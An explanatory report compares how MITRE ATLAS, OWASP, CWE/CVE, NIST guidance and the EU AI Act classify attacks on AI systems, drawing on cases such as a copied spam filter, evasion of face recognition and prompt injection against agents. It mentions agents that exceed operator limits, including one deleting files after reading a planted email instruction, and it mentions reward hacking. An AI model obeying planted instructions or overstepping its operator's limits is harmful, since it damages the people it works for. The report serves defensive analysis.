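Like other recent documents from US agencies, the draft uses "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier ones used "AI". In the abstract, "the life cycle of AI systems" is now "the life cycle of SI systems", and the rest of the sentence is almost unchanged. The term seems to include systems that do not outperform people. Cline's agent would count as an SI agent under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines one as a system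 that takes in information and acts on its own towards a goal, typically a generative model with software that gives it tools.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes what an attacker does and in what order. Security teams need this information when they investigate a break-in or plan a test. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies trace whole attacks as sequences of techniques.

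The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. The other two are "AI Model Access", which ranges from querying a public service to full knowledge of a model's internals, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers preparation such as training a surrogate or poisoning the target. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this staging offline, where it is hard to prevent.

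Since September 2025, MITRE has also labelled each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels separate laboratory results from crime, which many lists of AI threats don't do. But a technique needs only one incident to be labeled "realized", so the number of realized techniques would not show how often attackers use them. The label also doesn't mean that anyone fooled a model. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is realized, and it consists of finding models, data and software that are already public. Its sub-technique for collecting public datasets is only demonstrated.

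PromptRiskDB, an independent copy of the catalogue, lists "Evade AI Model" as another realized technique. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* defines it to include both altered inputs and deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data. In one ATLAS case study, two people in China used manipulated video to get past a tax system's face recognition and collected about $77 million through fake invoices. This was a serious crime against a learned component, but it is not evidence that criminals compute adversarial examples.

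ATLAS has grown quickly.

| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |

The earlier figures are MITRE's. For August 2026, the first three figures come from *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel that credits MITRE, and the last two come from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which indexes MITRE's data file from May, also lists 101 techniques. EC-Council gives 170, apparently because it adds in the sub-techniques of a slightly older version.

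The growth of the ATLAS catalogue is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which MITRE and 16 companies set out to extend the catalogue, especially for agents and language models. MITRE also moved to monthly releases.

The distinction between MITRE's two catalogues is becoming less clear. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI. A team that searches only one catalogue may now miss part of an attack.

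### Lists for developers

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) was meant to give developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. It lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, including poisoning and model stealing. It also lists six unintentional failures, including ordinary changes in the data, incomplete testing, and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. Other schemes mostly leave out unintentional failures.

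OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes top-ten lists of the risks that developers should deal with first. It has separate lists for machine learning, applications built on language models, and agents. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 list for language models. The lists mix attacks with design mistakes such as "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task requires.

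That mixture makes the lists practical, because developers can remove a permission even when they have no control over attackers. It also makes the lists less suitable for counting incidents, since one incident can fit several categories. The Cline compromise, for example, could be listed under prompt injection, excessive agency or supply chain. The rankings are also based largely on expert judgement, so a high ranking is weak evidence that an attack is common.

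### Records of weaknesses and flaws

MITRE also runs two reference systems that security teams use daily. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of mistake, and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws in particular products. For example, buffer overflow is a CWE entry, while a specific buffer overflow in one version of a program gets a CVE number. Scanning tools, security notices and patching deadlines refer to CVE numbers.

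CWE-1039, added in 2018, covers automated recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle inputs altered to fool them. It would apply to an image classifier fooled by a few stickers. CWE-1427, added in 2024, covers software that builds a language model's prompt from outside text in a way that lets the text act as an instruction. EchoLeak is an instance of that general problem, and its CVE number refers only to the flaw in Microsoft's product.

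### What organisations should do, and what EU law requires

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, builds on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which divides an organisation's security work into governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. For each part, the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It can help a company find gaps in its security programme, but an investigator would not use it to name an attack.

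Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding and requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their developers must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so much depends on the technical standards that European bodies are writing to support it.

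The EU has postponed the start date of Article 15 from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Vehicles come under their own approval rules. A recruitment system that job seekers have learned to game would fall under the article from December 2027.

Most security software would fall outside the EU AI Act's rule on evasion and poisoning, which applies to high-risk systems. Spam filters and malware detectors are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. AI that helps keep critical infrastructure safe is on the list, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The rule may therefore not cover a detector that watches a water plant for intruders, even though attackers have a strong reason to use both evasion and poisoning against it.

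### One case under four schemes

Researchers attacked Proofpoint's mail filter. They used leaked scores to build a copy of its scoring model, then used the copy to write malicious mail. Each classification scheme describes this attack differently.

| Scheme | Classification | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno's axes (2006) | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | The researchers left the model unchanged and wanted bad mail accepted | The copying of the model, and the leak |
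| NIST's taxonomy (2025) | Predictive AI in use; model extraction (NISTAML.031), then black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | Two different goals, and how little the attacker knew | The leak that made copying easy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Create Proxy AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model | The order of the steps, which a red team can repeat | How severe the flaw was |
| CVE | CVE-2019-20634, in Proofpoint Email Protection | The product, the affected versions and the leaking headers | Other ways to copy the same filter |

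In 2020, the CVE record was most useful to Proofpoint customers, because it identified headers they could remove. A rival company checking its own filter would learn less from the record than from NIST's two entries, which apply to any product whose outputs outsiders can collect.

In ATLAS, the label "realized" applies to a technique, not to every case study that uses it. "Evade AI Model" has this label, but in the Proofpoint case study, the people who attacked the filter were researchers.

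None of the four schemes records how much malicious mail reached an inbox. Proofpoint's own severity rating comes closest, but it is only a judgement about what an attacker could do.

### Cybersecurity or reliability

Some of the failures these schemes classify also happen without an attacker. Dirt can hide part of a road sign just as a sticker can, and a classifier can mislabel an unusual photograph when nobody is trying to fool it. Microsoft lists calculated changes to an input as intentional failures and "natural adversarial examples" as unintentional ones, although the model makes the same kind of mistake in both cases. On one view, the problem is therefore reliability, and engineers should fix the model regardless of who supplied the input.

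A legal-sounding argument also supports that view. Security traditionally deals with people who act without permission. Microsoft's paper records whether each intentional failure involves unauthorised access in this ordinary sense, and seven of the 11 do not, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing. For example, a spammer can add harmless words to a message and send it without unauthorised access to any system.

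Adversarial machine learning is arguably a security problem because an attacker searches for mistakes and repeats them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spam filter handles 10 million messages a day and misjudges one in a million. Ordinary mail produces about 10 errors a day, which most companies would accept. If a spammer finds one message that the filter misjudges and sends 10,000 copies in a day, the errors rise to about 10,010. The filter's accuracy on ordinary mail has not changed, so a reliability test would not reveal the problem.

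In experiments, McAfee's sign classifier and the detector on the hydraulic test rig both did well against random changes but much worse against calculated ones. Ordinary reliability testing is still worth doing because it can find the weaknesses that simple tricks exploit, but it can't replace a test by someone trying to make the model fail.

Official schemes differ in how they separate attacks from other problems. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Article 15 deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next. According to NIST, the report on its 2026 workshop covers attacks together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

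Agents make it harder to distinguish attacks from failures that no adversary caused. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or from "any adversarial source". An agent that deletes files because of a sentence planted in an email has therefore been attacked, while one that deletes them through its own mistaken reasoning has caused a control incident. The agencies apply established cybersecurity practices to control incidents too, including monitoring, evidence collection and containment. This is sensible because responders may need to shut the agent down well before they know whether anyone planted the sentence.

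### Whether a general weakness can have a number

Proofpoint's leaking headers got a CVE number because they were a specific flaw in one product and the company could tell customers what to change. The underlying weakness is that someone who can experiment with a learned filter can usually find a way past it, and it is less clear what to do about that.

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability notice, VU#425163, covering every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The center treated the weakness as a property of the algorithm and said it knew of no specific practical solution.

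Supporters of numbering can point out that a numbered flaw appears in scanning tools and on somebody's task list, while nobody may be responsible for a problem described only in research papers. Customers can also use the number to ask a vendor about the flaw.

The main objection to giving the general weakness a CVE number is that a number is useful only if it separates some products from others. If a bank has 40 learned classifiers and all of them have the weakness, the number marks all 40 permanently and does not help the bank decide what to do. A number for a particular leak might mark three of the 40, and staff can fix those and close the record. CVE's rules for counting flaws depend heavily on whether a vendor can fix each one independently, which suits leaks much better than adversarial examples. CWE already has a place for the general weakness.

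That division of labour works for clear cases, but others are harder to assign. Cylance patched the specific flaw that Skylight had found, but the CERT Coordination Center doubted that the product was safe from similar tricks. A customer who saw the record closed might have concluded that it was. Retraining raises the same difficulty, because a new version of a model may block every known attack message but miss others that the old version caught.

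NIST recommends continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, and vulnerability records could be updated continuously too. A model's record would be more accurate if it listed which attacks had succeeded against which version, when, and after how many attempts, and if vendors reopened it for each new version. "Fixed" would then mean that the listed attacks no longer worked.

### Where extortion belongs

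Most of these schemes classify an attack by its method or by the property it violates. They treat data poisoning the same way whether the attacker wants a ransom, a favourable verdict or publicity. NIST's taxonomy includes the attacker's goals but defines them as the system properties the attacker wants to violate, so financial gain is not one of them.

A technical defence can usually ignore the attacker's motive, because the same screening catches bad records whatever the reason they were planted. The motive matters more in responding to an attack, because a victim of extortion also needs lawyers, negotiators and a way to check the extortionist's claim.

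ENCFORGE, the ransomware that looks for model files, is fairly easy to classify. ATT&CK has long listed encrypting data to disrupt a victim as a technique, and the "Impact" tactic in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, covers the destruction of AI systems and data. ATT&CK also counts extortion as a form of financial theft, so an analyst could describe a ransom for poisoned data by combining that technique with a poisoning technique from ATLAS.

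If a criminal falsely claims to have poisoned a dataset, no attack on the model has taken place, so schemes for classifying such attacks don't cover the bluff. The company may still pay the criminal or spend a great deal on rebuilding. Recording the event as poisoning would overstate how often poisoning happens, but if it is recorded only as fraud, the record will omit that the fraud worked because of a fear about AI.

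A separate field for motive would solve most of this. VERIS, a format for describing security incidents that Verizon uses in its annual report on data breaches, already records the attacker's motive separately from the action. Analysts could do the same for attacks on AI and add a field for whether anyone has confirmed the tampering. The record for a bluff would read "financial motive, poisoning claimed, not confirmed", and someone counting real cases of poisoning could leave it out.
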